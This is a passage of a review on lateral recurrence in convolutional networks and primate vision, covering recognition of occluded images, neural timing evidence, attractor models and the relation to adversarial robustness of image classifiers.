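# Lateral recurrence in convolutional networks and primate vision: recognizing degraded images and resisting adversarial perturbations

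## Background: recurrent vision, degraded images and adversarial perturbations

In lateral recurrence, units in the same layer of a neural network, or neurons in the same area of the brain, connect to each other, so their activity at one moment affects their activity at the next. The visual cortex of humans and monkeys has many such connections. Most of the progress in machine vision during the 2010s came from feedforward convolutional networks, which lack these connections and pass signals from pixels to label once, without loops.

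Feedforward networks misclassify many images that people recognize easily, such as a photograph of an animal half hidden by a fence. They also fail on adversarial perturbations, which are changes that an attacker computes to cause an error and which are often too small for a person to notice. Primates seem to need extra processing time and recurrent connections to recognize the half-hidden animal, and some researchers have inferred that recurrence could also protect artificial networks against adversarial perturbations. Both abilities are called robustness, but they require different measurements.

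### The ventral stream and its timing

Signals from the eye pass through the thalamus and enter the cortex at the primary visual area, V1, at the back of the head. The ventral stream, the chain of areas that supports object recognition, runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. V1 neurons respond to simple features in a small patch of the scene, such as an edge of one orientation, while IT neurons respond to complex shapes, such as faces, over much larger patches. Lesions at the back of the stream blind part of the visual field, and lesions of IT can impair the ability to tell complex objects apart (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012, *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*).

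This system has three kinds of connection. Feedforward connections run upward, from V1 toward IT. Lateral connections, also called horizontal, link neurons within one area. Top-down feedback connections run from a higher area back to a lower one. Wyatte, Jilk and O'Reilly (2014) say in *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* that these are nearly as dense as feedforward connections. Recurrence includes both lateral connections and top-down feedback, but the literature uses the term inconsistently. Wyatte and colleagues, for example, use "local recurrent processing" to mean feedback between neighboring areas, excluding lateral connections.

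Lateral connections plausibly help join up contours. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, cite evidence that lateral signals relate collinear edges, short edges that lie along a common line. The brain can't hold a template for every possible smooth outline, but a local rule about which neighboring edges belong together can trace any of them if applied repeatedly. Lateral connections can also support competition, in which neurons that represent incompatible interpretations suppress each other until one interpretation dominates.

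Timing is the main clue to which connections are involved. Kreiman's textbook chapter *Adventures into terra incognita* (2018) lists mean response latencies in macaques of 66 milliseconds for V1, 82 for V2 and 104 for V4, and gives about 100 for IT. The IT figure comes from different recordings, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. As a rule of thumb, each stage adds about 15 milliseconds. Latencies vary enough within each area that the fastest V2 neurons can fire before the slowest V1 neurons.

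Recurrent processing starts early in the visual response. Wyatte and colleagues report that IT first responds 80 to 100 milliseconds after an image appears, and that an area can send feedback to the one below it within as little as 10 milliseconds of responding. Attention signals from frontal and parietal cortex affect early visual areas later, at 150 to 170 milliseconds at the earliest. Consistent with this, *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* found that human responses to pictures shown in very quick succession peaked at about 100 milliseconds, which leaves time for local loops but little for feedback from the top of the hierarchy.

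In *Beyond the feedforward sweep*, Kreiman and Serre describe roughly the first 150 milliseconds of processing as mainly feedforward and the later phase as dominated by feedback, with no sharp boundary between them. Researchers therefore treat the late response, IT activity from about 150 milliseconds onward, as a sign of recurrence. Kreiman and Serre also expect top-down signals to be faster than lateral ones, but the late response is only weak evidence of which kind of recurrence is present.

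Researchers have long disagreed about how much object recognition depends on recurrent processing. DiCarlo and colleagues argue that a largely feedforward cascade accounts for "core object recognition", the ability to name an object after less than 200 milliseconds of viewing despite changes in its position, size, pose and background. *Beyond core object recognition* treats recognizing occluded objects as a harder problem outside this core, one that the first wave of neural activity may not solve.

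### Convolutional networks with and without loops

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across an image. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, and the layer typically sets negative sums to zero. The grid of results from one filter is a feature map. The next layer takes these maps as input. The last layer gives every category a score, and the network labels the image with the highest-scoring category. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores are. It does this using the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest.

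A convolutional network with lateral recurrence processes the same image over several time steps. On each step, a layer combines the signal from the layer below with its own feature maps from the previous step, which reach it through a separate set of weights. *Incorporating Visual Cortical Lateral Connection Properties into CNN* (2025) describes these connections as running within a feature map or between feature maps of the same layer. Suppose a fence post covers part of an animal's back. On the first step, the units that detect an edge there get no signal from below, while their neighbors on either side are active. On the second step, the neighbors' activity arrives through the lateral weights and can activate the silent units. Each later step extends this influence by one neighborhood.

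Any recurrent network that runs for a finite number of steps can be unrolled into an equivalent feedforward network. Unrolling means writing out each time step as a new layer with the same weights, so that all connections run from input to output. In an example from Kreiman and Serre, a single recurrent layer that runs for $N$ recurrent steps becomes a feedforward network of $N+1$ layers with identical weights. Conversely, van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) note in *Going in circles is the way forward* that a feedforward network is a recurrent network whose recurrent weights are all zero. They also cite work by Liao and Poggio on residual networks, which are very deep feedforward networks with connections that skip over layers. Residual networks with certain weights held identical are formally equivalent to recurrent networks, and they perform about as well on standard tests as residual networks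 without that constraint.

A deep enough feedforward network can compute anything that a recurrent network computes in a fixed time. But the recurrent network reuses its weights and units, so it needs fewer of them, and it can run longer on a hard image. However, engineers usually train recurrent networks by unrolling them for a set number of steps and optimizing the output at those steps only. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that nothing guarantees sensible behavior if the network runs longer.

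### Degraded images

A degraded image is one that something has made harder to recognize without computing the change to fool a particular system. The research on recurrence uses several kinds:

- occlusion, in which another object or a patch covers part of the target;
- missing parts, in which only fragments of the object remain visible;
- clutter, in which other objects or a busy background surround or overlap the target;
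- noise, blur and low contrast, which affect the whole image.

Occlusion and missing parts differ from other kinds of degradation because part of the object is absent from the image. Recognition then requires pattern completion, which means recovering the representation of the whole object from its visible parts. Wyatte and colleagues sketch how top-down feedback could do this. If only the wheels of a bicycle are visible, some of the IT neurons that respond to bicycles become active. Their feedback excites lower-level neurons for the frame, handlebars and saddle, which then drive the rest of the IT population.

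Experimenters usually make such images by a fixed procedure. In *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition*, O'Reilly, Wyatte and colleagues (2013) covered objects with randomly placed circular patches that matched the gray background, and added more patches to make the task harder. The patches had soft edges so that they wouldn't add contours. The background was plain, so the task tested object completion without clutter.

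*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known collection of degraded images in machine learning. It applies 15 corruptions, including random noise, motion blur, snow, fog and compression artifacts, at five strengths each to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large labeled image set. It has neither occlusion by objects nor clutter, so a good score on it is weak evidence of pattern completion. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train networks on these corruptions, partly because earlier work had found that training on one type of blur does not generalize to others.

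Challenge images, which primates recognize easily but a given feedforward network gets wrong, are a borderline case. Researchers select them based on the network's errors but do not compute a change to the pixels.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an image with correct label $y$, and $D$ the distribution from which images and labels come. Let $C$ be a collection of degradations $c$, each with some probability. Average-case robustness is the classifier's expected accuracy when chance picks the degradation:

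$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

Worst-case robustness replaces chance with an opponent. For every image, the most harmful perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ counts, and the image scores 1 only if the classifier is right even then:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\right]$$

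The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and $p$ specifies the norm used to measure the size of $\delta$. With $p=\infty$, that size is the largest change to any single pixel value. The average-case formula comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich. Their worst-case formula has the minimum outside the probability, which taken literally means that all images share one perturbation. The version here lets the opponent choose a new perturbation for each image, as the attacks in this literature do, and its score is never higher than theirs.

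A photograph of a dog that is 224 pixels on each side, with three color values per pixel, consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255. A perturbation budget of 8/255 allows each number to move up or down by at most 8 levels, which a viewer would hardly notice. If, in a hypothetical test, a network still classifies the photograph as "dog" with 9,990 of 10,000 random patterns of this size added, its average-case score on the photograph is 99.9 percent. Its worst-case score is zero if even one pattern within the budget changes the classification to "cat". There are up to $17^{150{,}528}$ possible patterns in whole brightness levels, so random sampling may never find a harmful one.

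The two measurements also usually differ in how much the image changes. Snow or a fence post can change pixels by far more than 8 levels, whereas adversarial perturbations are limited to small changes. Those small changes are tailored to the network, while degradations typically are not.

### Attacks and adversarial training

Since nobody can check every possible perturbation, researchers estimate worst-case robustness by attacking the network. A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because a better attack might have found it. In some networks, misleading gradients (gradient masking) cause weak attacks to fail, which makes the defense look stronger than it is. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that new attacks often defeat new defenses quickly.

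A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the network, including its weights and gradients. If the network is recurrent, the attacker can unroll it and follow the gradient back through every time step. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and can only submit images and observe the outputs, or compute perturbations on a different network and hope that they transfer.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest white-box attack. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$, the maximum allowed, in whichever direction raises the loss: $x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. This single step takes little compute, but it works well only where the loss is nearly linear for changes up to $\varepsilon$.

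Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step takes the image outside the budget, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted image. It is usually a much stronger attack than FGSM because it can follow a curved loss.

In adversarial training, the engineer attacks the current network at each stage, often with PGD, and trains it on the resulting images with their correct labels. This defense targets worst-case robustness directly and does not need recurrence.

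### From recurrence to adversarial robustness

Few papers fully argue that recurrence should help against adversarial attacks. Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020) come close in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*. They observe that human perception withstands noise and adversarial attacks far better than neural networks do, and propose that the brain uses an internal model to revise its interpretation of the input. They therefore give a convolutional network a top-down path that plays a similar role, and report considerably better adversarial robustness than in conventional feedforward networks. Because their feedback is top-down and generative, the result is not evidence that lateral connections have the same effect.

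Others state parts of the idea. *Brain-like combination of feedforward and recurrent network components achieves prototype extraction* (2022) presents recurrence as a way to make networks less fragile to distortions and adversarial examples alike. As recently as 2026, *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) named recurrence among the usual means of making artificial networks robust. Spelled out, the inference has three premises and a conclusion:

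1. **Primates recognize degraded images with the help of recurrence.** Recordings of neural activity bear on this, since they show when object identity becomes readable, and so do experiments that interrupt late processing and measure the loss of accuracy. Artificial networks trained on degraded images show whether recurrence can do the job, and comparisons with feedforward networks of matched size show whether the loops deserve the credit.

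2. **Primates resist small adversarial perturbations.** Hendrycks and Dietterich state as a fact that small changes do not fool human vision. Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, write more cautiously that the ventral stream "seems to be robust". The relevant evidence comes from showing adversarial images to people and monkeys. Experimenters cannot read gradients off a brain, so they have to compute the images on an artificial network or on a model of the neurons.

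3. **The same process explains both abilities.** In artificial networks, researchers can check whether accuracy on degraded images goes along with accuracy under attack. In primates, a direct test would interrupt recurrence and see whether resistance to adversarial images drops. Rival explanations matter here as well. Reddy and colleagues trace some robustness to the uneven sampling of the retina and to receptive fields of several sizes, and van Bergen and Kriegeskorte credit inference with a generative model, a model of how scenes produce images, for the robustness of two recurrent networks.

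4. **Therefore recurrence will make artificial networks robust to attack.** Strong white-box attacks on recurrent networks, with feedforward networks of similar size and training for comparison, test this directly. Such tests can confirm or refute the conclusion whatever the truth about primates.

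## Recordings and models of how the brain recognizes heavily occluded objects

Heavy occlusion is a good test of whether recurrence helps primates recognize degraded images, because it requires pattern completion. If recurrent processing completes the pattern, object identity should appear later in visual cortex for occluded objects than for whole ones, and cutting processing short should impair recognition of occluded objects more.

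### Recognizing objects from fragments

Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, asked 21 volunteers to sort pictures into animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles. The set had 40 partial images of each of 325 objects, for a total of 13,000. Each partial image showed the object only through small round windows, called bubbles, at random positions. Each picture stayed on the screen for 25 to 150 milliseconds, and then either a gray screen or a noise pattern over the same area replaced it.

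With the gray screen, volunteers were about 80 percent correct when 35 percent of the object was visible. At 10 percent visibility they were still 59 percent correct, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Longer exposures helped only slightly.

In some trials, a noise pattern appeared right after the image to cut short its processing, a technique called backward masking. The mask lowered accuracy for whole objects only at the shortest exposures, but for partial objects it caused large losses across a wide range of visibility levels whenever it arrived within 100 milliseconds. The picture was on the screen for just as long in the unmasked trials, so the volunteers must have needed the time after it disappeared. Based on other work about what masks do in the cortex, Tang and colleagues assume that the mask spares the first feedforward wave and interrupts later recurrent processing.

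Two variations gave similar results, with masking reducing accuracy in both. In one, a black surface hid part of the object, and recognition was easier than with bubbles. In the other, volunteers categorized unfamiliar shapes and could still do so when little of each shape was visible, so they did not need earlier experience with occluded examples of the same category.

Because the bubbles fell at random, all these figures measure average-case robustness only.

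### Later responses to fragments

The neural evidence comes from an earlier experiment, reported in *A role for recurrent processing in object completion* (Tang, Buia and colleagues, 2014). The subjects were 18 epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain so that surgeons could locate the source of their seizures. Each electrode picks up a field potential, the summed electrical activity of many nearby neurons. Most of the 1,699 electrodes were outside visual cortex because surgeons placed them according to medical need.

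The patients saw 25 objects for 150 milliseconds each, whole on about 30 percent of trials and through bubbles on the rest. The experimenters adjusted the number of bubbles until each patient was about 80 percent correct, which typically left 9 to 25 percent of the object visible. An electrode counted as selective if its signal distinguished the object categories. For whole objects, 113 electrodes passed both statistical tests for selectivity, and 30 electrodes remained selective for fragments. The selective responses to fragments were concentrated in higher visual areas, such as the fusiform gyrus on the underside of the temporal lobe.

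These electrodes responded selectively to different parts of the same object. Among pairs of partial images that showed the same object and both produced clearly selective responses, 45 percent had less than 5 percent of the object's area in common. Responses to partial images had about the same amplitude as those to whole objects, but they came later. In the main experiment, selectivity for whole objects emerged at a median of 155 milliseconds. For partial images, the median delay beyond that was 117 milliseconds by one statistical measure and 158 by another.

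Part of that delay may come from contrast, which alone can change the timing of visual responses. Fragments on a plain gray background have a different contrast from whole objects, so for six of the patients, the experimenters matched the contrast by putting all objects on a patterned background. With that background, the median delays were smaller, at 73 and 93 milliseconds. The 2018 paper gives a figure of about 50 milliseconds, citing these recordings and a study of monkey V4. The size of the delay depends on the images and the measure, but Tang and colleagues found a delay with every measure they tried in 2014.

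Responses to fragments were significantly delayed in the temporal lobe but not in early visual areas, and the delay tended to grow toward the front of the temporal lobe. If fragments simply produced a slow signal at the start of the pathway, responses in the early areas should have been delayed too.

In 2018, Tang and colleagues tried to connect these delays to masking. If the extra time reflects processing that a mask interrupts, masking should most impair recognition of the images with the latest neural responses. They chose two electrodes with strong selective signals and took the 650 partial images shown during those recordings. Then 33 new volunteers categorized the images with a mask. From each image's curve of accuracy against exposure time, the researchers computed a masking index, which is 0 if the mask has no effect and 0.8 if it reduces accuracy to chance. For example, the neural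 response to one partial view of an object peaked at 206 milliseconds, and the view had a masking index of 0.03. The response to another view of the same object peaked at 248 milliseconds, and that view had an index of 0.20.

For images from each electrode's preferred category, the correlation between neural delay and masking index was 0.37, after adjustment for image difficulty and recording site. This accounts for about 14 percent of the variance in masking. There was no significant correlation for the other categories. Each latency came from a single trial, and the delays and masking scores came from different people. Such noise usually weakens a real correlation, so the true one could be stronger. But the two electrodes were selected for their strong signals and are a very small sample of visual cortex.

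### Later responses to objects behind an occluder

Bubbles delete parts of an object without showing what hides them, but an actual occluder provides a cue to where the missing parts are. In *Beyond core object recognition*, Rajaei and colleagues therefore used pictures of a camel, a deer, a car and a motorcycle behind black circles that covered 0, 60 or 80 percent of the object. The images with no occlusion also contained circles, placed away from the object, so the presence of circles alone could not explain differences between the occlusion levels.

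Rajaei and colleagues showed fifteen volunteers each picture for 34 milliseconds during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field with sensors outside the head. For every millisecond, they trained a classifier to distinguish the objects in each pair using the pattern across 306 sensors. Without occlusion, the classifier first beat chance at 79 milliseconds and was most accurate at 139. With 60 percent occlusion, these times were 123 and 199 milliseconds. At 80 percent occlusion, the classifier never performed significantly above chance, so the timing evidence for occluded objects covers only the 60 percent level. People still recognized objects at 80 percent occlusion more often than chance, and Rajaei and colleagues suggest that noise in the MEG signal accounts for this mismatch.

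In half of the trials, a mask appeared 17 milliseconds after the picture disappeared. The mask did not significantly affect the classifier's accuracy for unoccluded objects, but for objects with 60 percent occlusion, accuracy under masking never rose significantly above chance. The loss was clearest between 185 and 237 milliseconds, around the time of the late peak. In a separate categorization experiment, the answers of 16 people showed the same pattern.

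A weak signal can look like a late one because it takes longer to rise above the noise. To separate the two, Rajaei and colleagues trained classifiers on unoccluded objects at each moment and tested them on occluded objects at every other moment, then did the reverse. If occlusion had only weakened the signal, one direction of training should have worked better than the other, but both worked about equally well. The matching moments also tended to be shifted in time, in opposite directions for the two tests. This shift appeared in 63 and 66 percent of the significant points, which favors a real delay.

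### What a delay can show

A delay shows that the brain takes longer to reach a state from which object identity can be read, but several mechanisms could cause this. A faint input could slow every feedforward stage, the signal could travel a longer feedforward route through additional areas, or it could circulate in a loop.

The controls make it unlikely that the faint input explains the whole effect, but they do much less to distinguish a longer feedforward route from a recurrent loop. Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* that late responses and masking effects "do not prove" that recurrence is involved, but strongly suggest processing that extends over time.

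Rajaei and colleagues argue that the recurrent loops are mostly local. Between 110 and 200 milliseconds, the most informative sensors stayed over the same region, the rear of the left temporal lobe. A classifier trained on activity at one moment also worked at many others, as expected if activity persisted instead of moving steadily from stage to stage. However, sensors outside the head cannot distinguish lateral connections within an area from feedback between neighboring areas. Rajaei and colleagues also say that long-range feedback may contribute, particularly with natural backgrounds.

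### An attractor model of pattern completion

A working model can at least show that lateral recurrence is enough to recognize heavily occluded objects. In 2018, Tang and colleagues began with AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward convolutional network. They trained a linear classifier to name the five categories from the activity of the 4,096 units in the last layer before the network's output. The classifier learned only from whole objects and was tested on fragments of other objects. It did better than chance but worse than people at every visibility level below 40 percent. Several deeper feedforward networks, including a 50-layer residual network, led to the same conclusion.

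In AlexNet's top layer, whole objects formed separate clusters by category. Fragments from different categories lay closer to each other than to their own whole objects, so boundaries learned from whole objects did not separate the fragments correctly. The farther a fragment's representation lay from the center of its category, the later the patients' neural response to it tended to be (correlation 0.30).

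Tang and colleagues then connected every unit in this top layer to every other unit, which turned the layer into an attractor network. An attractor is a stable pattern of activity toward which a network moves from similar starting points. The idea goes back to John Hopfield's networks of 1982. Here, each whole object has its own attractor, and the network recognizes a fragment as follows:

1. AlexNet processes the partial image in the usual way. The model converts the resulting top-layer activity into values of $+1$ and $-1$, which form the starting state $h_0$.
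2. Every unit adds up the activity of all the units, weighted by the matrix $W_h$. A function called satlins leaves sums between $-1$ and $1$ as they are and cuts larger or smaller ones to those limits. The update is

$$h_t=\mathrm{satlins}(W_h h_{t-1}).$$

3. The update repeats until no unit changes sign. The classifier then names the category from the final state.

A standard formula sets the weights in $W_h$ using only the top-layer patterns of the whole objects, so that each of these patterns is stable.

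A network with four units shows how this works. Let the stored pattern be $p=(1,1,-1,-1)$ and let the weights be

$$W=\tfrac12\,pp^{\mathsf T}=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&1&1\\-1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Units with the same sign in the stored pattern excite each other, and units with opposite signs inhibit each other. Suppose only the first and last units have information, so the starting state is $(1,0,0,-1)$. The second unit receives $\tfrac12(1\cdot 1+1\cdot 0-1\cdot 0-1\cdot(-1))=1$, which is its correct value. The same calculation for all four units gives $(1,1,-1,-1)$, so the network recovers $p$ in one step. On the next step, the weighted sums are $(2,2,-2,-2)$, which satlins cuts back to $(1,1,-1,-1)$, and the network stays there.

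Completion takes longer with less information. From $(1,0,0,0)$, the first step gives only $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, and the network needs a second step to reach $p$. This connects the model to the recordings, where a fragment that starts farther from its whole object should also need more time.

In the full model the starting values are all $+1$ or $-1$, so missing parts appear as wrong signs rather than zeros. The small network can correct wrong signs too. For example, it reaches $p$ in one step from $(1,-1,-1,-1)$, in which the second unit is wrong. But a network that stores many patterns can also settle on the wrong one. An attacker could compute a change that causes this error, whereas missing parts are not chosen to cause it. The network's success with fragments therefore doesn't show whether attractors would correct adversarial perturbations.

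The recurrent model classified 57 percent of the partial images correctly, significantly more than the original AlexNet layer, and came closer to human accuracy. It improved over roughly the first 10 to 20 steps and then leveled off. Over the same steps, its pattern of easy and hard objects became more like the volunteers', although people remained much better at recognizing faces.

Tang and colleagues also masked the model by feeding it AlexNet's response to the noise pattern. Accuracy was 58 percent when the mask arrived after 256 steps and 37 percent when it arrived after two. The qualitative match with human behavior is good, but a model step has no fixed duration in milliseconds, so the model's time course cannot be compared directly with that of humans.

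The added connections are all lateral, but unlike convolutional ones, they are not limited to neighbors in the image. The recurrent weights also store the whole objects, which gives the model information that the plain AlexNet layer lacks. Tang and colleagues partly addressed this by training AlexNet further on the same 325 whole objects. Its performance at low visibility did not improve, so exposure to the whole objects was not enough by itself.

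### Depth as a rival explanation

Tang and colleagues caution that their result does not prove feedforward networks cannot recognize fragments, because they tested only a handful of infinitely many possible ones. They also acknowledge that their recurrent network could be unrolled into a feedforward one.

In *Beyond core object recognition*, Rajaei and colleagues compared AlexNet with a network they describe as having five convolutional layers with local recurrent connections. Unlike Tang and colleagues, they included occluded images when training the final classifier, which they trained on two occlusion levels and tested on the remaining one. Both networks matched people on unoccluded objects. Under occlusion, AlexNet fell behind, while the recurrent network reached human accuracy after 13 recurrent stages at 60 percent occlusion and after 43 stages at 80 percent.

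The recurrent network also matched the brain recordings more closely. The researchers measured how much a model's responses to each pair of images differed and compared this with how much the MEG signal differed for the same pair. Between 80 and 150 milliseconds after an occluded image appeared, the two models matched the signal about equally well. Between 151 and 300 milliseconds, only the recurrent model explained any part of the signal that the other did not.

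Yet this recurrent network is a standard 152-layer residual network. Rajaei and colleagues grouped its layers into five blocks and treated the layers inside each block as successive time steps. Those layers do not share weights, so the network is not recurrent in the ordinary sense. The comparison is therefore also between a shallow feedforward network and a very deep one. Rajaei and colleagues themselves consider the number of nonlinear transformations to be the key difference, and they do not rule out that much deeper feedforward networks could handle occlusion. They prefer the recurrent interpretation because the visual system has only a few areas in sequence.

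Kang and colleagues provide more direct evidence for the rival view. They trained 23 network designs on occluded objects, and a deep feedforward network did nearly as well as the best recurrent one. Human-level accuracy on occluded images is therefore not evidence of recurrence by itself, and evidence for recurrence in the brain has to come from anatomy and recordings.

### Feedback from prefrontal cortex

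Recordings from single neurons can follow a signal between areas more closely than MEG can. For *Dynamic representation of partially occluded objects in primate prefrontal and visual cortex* (2017), Fyall, El-Shamayleh and colleagues trained two monkeys to compare shapes. A complete shape appeared for 600 milliseconds. After a 200-millisecond gap, a test shape appeared for another 600 milliseconds, either complete or behind randomly placed dots. The monkey then looked left or right to report whether the shapes were the same. The experimenters changed the size of the dots to vary how much of the shape was visible.

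The recordings covered 85 neurons in V4 and 381 in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a frontal region that exchanges signals with V4 and IT. V4 neurons initially fired most for complete shapes and less as the dots covered more of the shape. In prefrontal cortex, 216 neurons responded to the test shape, and 98 of these were sensitive to the amount of occlusion. In contrast to the V4 neurons, 71 of those 98 tended to fire more strongly when more of the shape was hidden. As a group, the prefrontal neurons also distinguished between the two shapes better when dots covered them.

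Thirty of the 85 V4 neurons had two separate response peaks, at median times of 84 and 214 milliseconds. The prefrontal response peaked in between, at a median of 157 milliseconds. During the second V4 peak, the neurons favored moderately occluded shapes more than they had during the first. They also got better at distinguishing between occluded shapes, but not between complete ones. Fyall and colleagues infer that prefrontal cortex receives a weak shape signal from V4, amplifies it when something covers the shape, and sends it back.

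Fyall and colleagues built a small model to check that a feedback loop between V4 and prefrontal cortex could produce the recorded activity. It has two V4 units, each preferring a different shape, and two prefrontal units that receive input from them. Another signal amplifies the prefrontal responses as occlusion increases, and the prefrontal units then excite the V4 units they prefer. The model's V4 units have a second peak in their responses, which disappears without the feedback. Because the components and parameters were chosen to reproduce the data, the model shows that such a loop is possible but not that the brain has one.

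The recordings have other limitations, most of which Fyall and colleagues list. They recorded the two areas in separate sessions, so they could not check whether a strong prefrontal response preceded a strong second peak on the same trial. Each session used only two shapes, which made the task much easier than naming an object. The monkeys also had to wait before answering, so their decisions may not have depended on the second peak. The experimenters did not switch off prefrontal cortex to see whether the second peak would vanish.

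*Brain Functional Representation of Highly Occluded Object Recognition* (2023) provides some parallel evidence in humans, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Objects that were 70 or 90 percent occluded produced stronger activity than objects that were 10 percent occluded, both in the occipital lobe and in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region deep in the frontal lobe. This is a different frontal region from the one in the monkeys. The extra activity could also reflect effort, because heavily occluded objects are harder to recognize. Difficulty is a less likely explanation in the monkeys, because many of their prefrontal neurons also carried information about which shape was present.

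If the account by Fyall and colleagues is right, a network with lateral connections alone copies only part of the mechanism. But they also suggest that a few prefrontal fibers might reach V4 and that lateral connections there could spread their signal, which would help explain why the second peak comes so late.

It is less clear whether completion also involves the earliest visual areas. *Amodal completion across the brain* (2024) reports that some human studies detected activity related to the hidden parts of objects in early visual cortex, while others did not. One fMRI experiment it discusses found that early areas represented only the visible parts up to 100 milliseconds and the completed object after 250 milliseconds. That order would fit a signal returning from higher areas.

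### The occluder as a source of information

More recent experiments examine how the brain uses the occluder itself. Ramírez-Haro, Moerel and colleagues (2026), in *The neural processes of illusory occlusion in object recognition*, used an illusory shape as the occluder. Dark disks, each with a missing wedge, can be arranged to create the impression of a triangle or square that has no real edges. The researchers cut away part of an object so that such a shape appeared to cover it. In the comparison condition, they rotated the disks, which removed the illusory shape but left the object just as incomplete.

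People recognized partial objects no better when they saw an illusory occluder, whether they were sorting objects into biological and nonbiological or matching an object to a word. This suggests that seeing an occluder does not help the brain fill in what is missing. Scalp recordings of electrical brain activity from 29 people contained information about the partial object from about 100 milliseconds, but the illusory shape could be detected only from about 150. Most of the evidence favored no difference in object information with and without the illusion, apart from effects that the researchers considered too brief to count.

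This result limits how widely the delay account applies. The objects remained easy to recognize despite the missing parts, and Ramírez-Haro and colleagues suggest that the brain may not have needed to fill them in. Some incomplete objects may therefore be recognizable from their visible parts alone. The experiment doesn't contradict the earlier delays, however, because the researchers report no comparison of response times between partial and whole objects. The illusory occluder may also have arrived too late to help.

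Seeing the occluder clearly seems to help people recognize the object behind it. Kang and colleagues propose that the brain first identifies the object in front and then uses it to account for the missing features of the object behind, a process called explaining-away. They tested this online, analyzing the 41 of 182 participants who passed checks for attention and response time. On each trial, participants saw one object alone, then a picture in which one object partly covered another, and had to name the object behind. They were correct 76.5 percent of the time when the first object was the same as the occluder, compared with 72.5 percent when it was a different object. They also answered about 40 milliseconds sooner, and their accuracy was higher at low, medium and high levels of occlusion.

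The preview let people start processing the occluder early, so the result supports the idea that the order of processing matters, but it doesn't require a recurrent loop. Kang and colleagues built feedforward networks that identified the front object at an earlier layer than the one behind it, and these networks also recognized the hidden object better than versions with the reverse order.

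## Monkey recordings for images that feedforward networks get wrong

In the occlusion experiments, researchers decided in advance what would make an image hard to recognize. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) instead used the errors of a feedforward network to find hard images. They reasoned that if monkeys easily recognize an image that the network gets wrong, the monkeys may be using recurrent processing that the network lacks, and the object's identity should take longer to appear in IT cortex. They aimed to disprove the hypothesis that core object recognition does not require recurrence.

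### Choosing the images

The set contained 1,320 images of ten objects, including a bear, a car, a chair and a face. Most were computer-generated pictures of an object in a random position, size and orientation on an unrelated background. Some images also had occlusion, blur, missing parts or clutter, and 200 were ordinary photographs.

Two monkeys saw each image for 100 milliseconds. After a short blank, two objects appeared, and the monkey had to look at the one it had just seen. Eighty-eight people did the same task online. To test AlexNet, Kar and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activity of its last layer before the output and scored them on images not used in training.

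They measured performance on each image with the sensitivity index

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A score of 0 means guessing. If two observers have the same false alarm rate, a gap of 1.5 could separate one who recognizes the image 95 percent of the time from one who does so 56 percent of the time.

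An image counted as a challenge image if the monkeys scored at least 1.5 higher than AlexNet, and as a control image if the two scores differed by no more than 0.4. These criteria gave 266 challenge images and 149 control images, and the other 905 were in neither group. Monkeys took about 12 milliseconds longer to respond to challenge images than to control images, and people took 25 milliseconds longer. Kar and colleagues saw no single property that distinguished the two groups.

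### Object solution time

Electrode arrays in the monkeys' IT cortex provided 424 usable recording sites, most of the data being the combined spikes of several neurons near each electrode. From these recordings, Kar and colleagues computed an object solution time for each image, the moment at which IT activity identifies the object as accurately as the monkeys do:

1. They counted the spikes at every site in successive windows of 10 milliseconds, which gave 424 numbers per window.
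2. For each window, they trained ten linear classifiers, one per object, and tested them on images left out of the training. This produced a $d'$ score for every image in every window.
3. They found the time at which the classifiers' score for an image came within the margin of error of the monkeys' own score.

Suppose the monkeys score 2.0 on an image, and the classifiers score 1.5 at 125 milliseconds and 2.5 at 135. Ignoring the margin of error, the solution time is about 130 milliseconds.

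IT activity reached the monkeys' accuracy for about 91 percent of challenge images and 97 percent of control images. The median solution time was 145 milliseconds for challenge images and 115 milliseconds for control images. Kar and colleagues balanced the two groups for the monkeys' accuracy, so greater difficulty for the monkeys does not simply explain the 30-millisecond lag. This lag is shorter than the 50 to 100 milliseconds that Kang and colleagues give as the usual delay for occluded objects.

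### Ruling out a slow input

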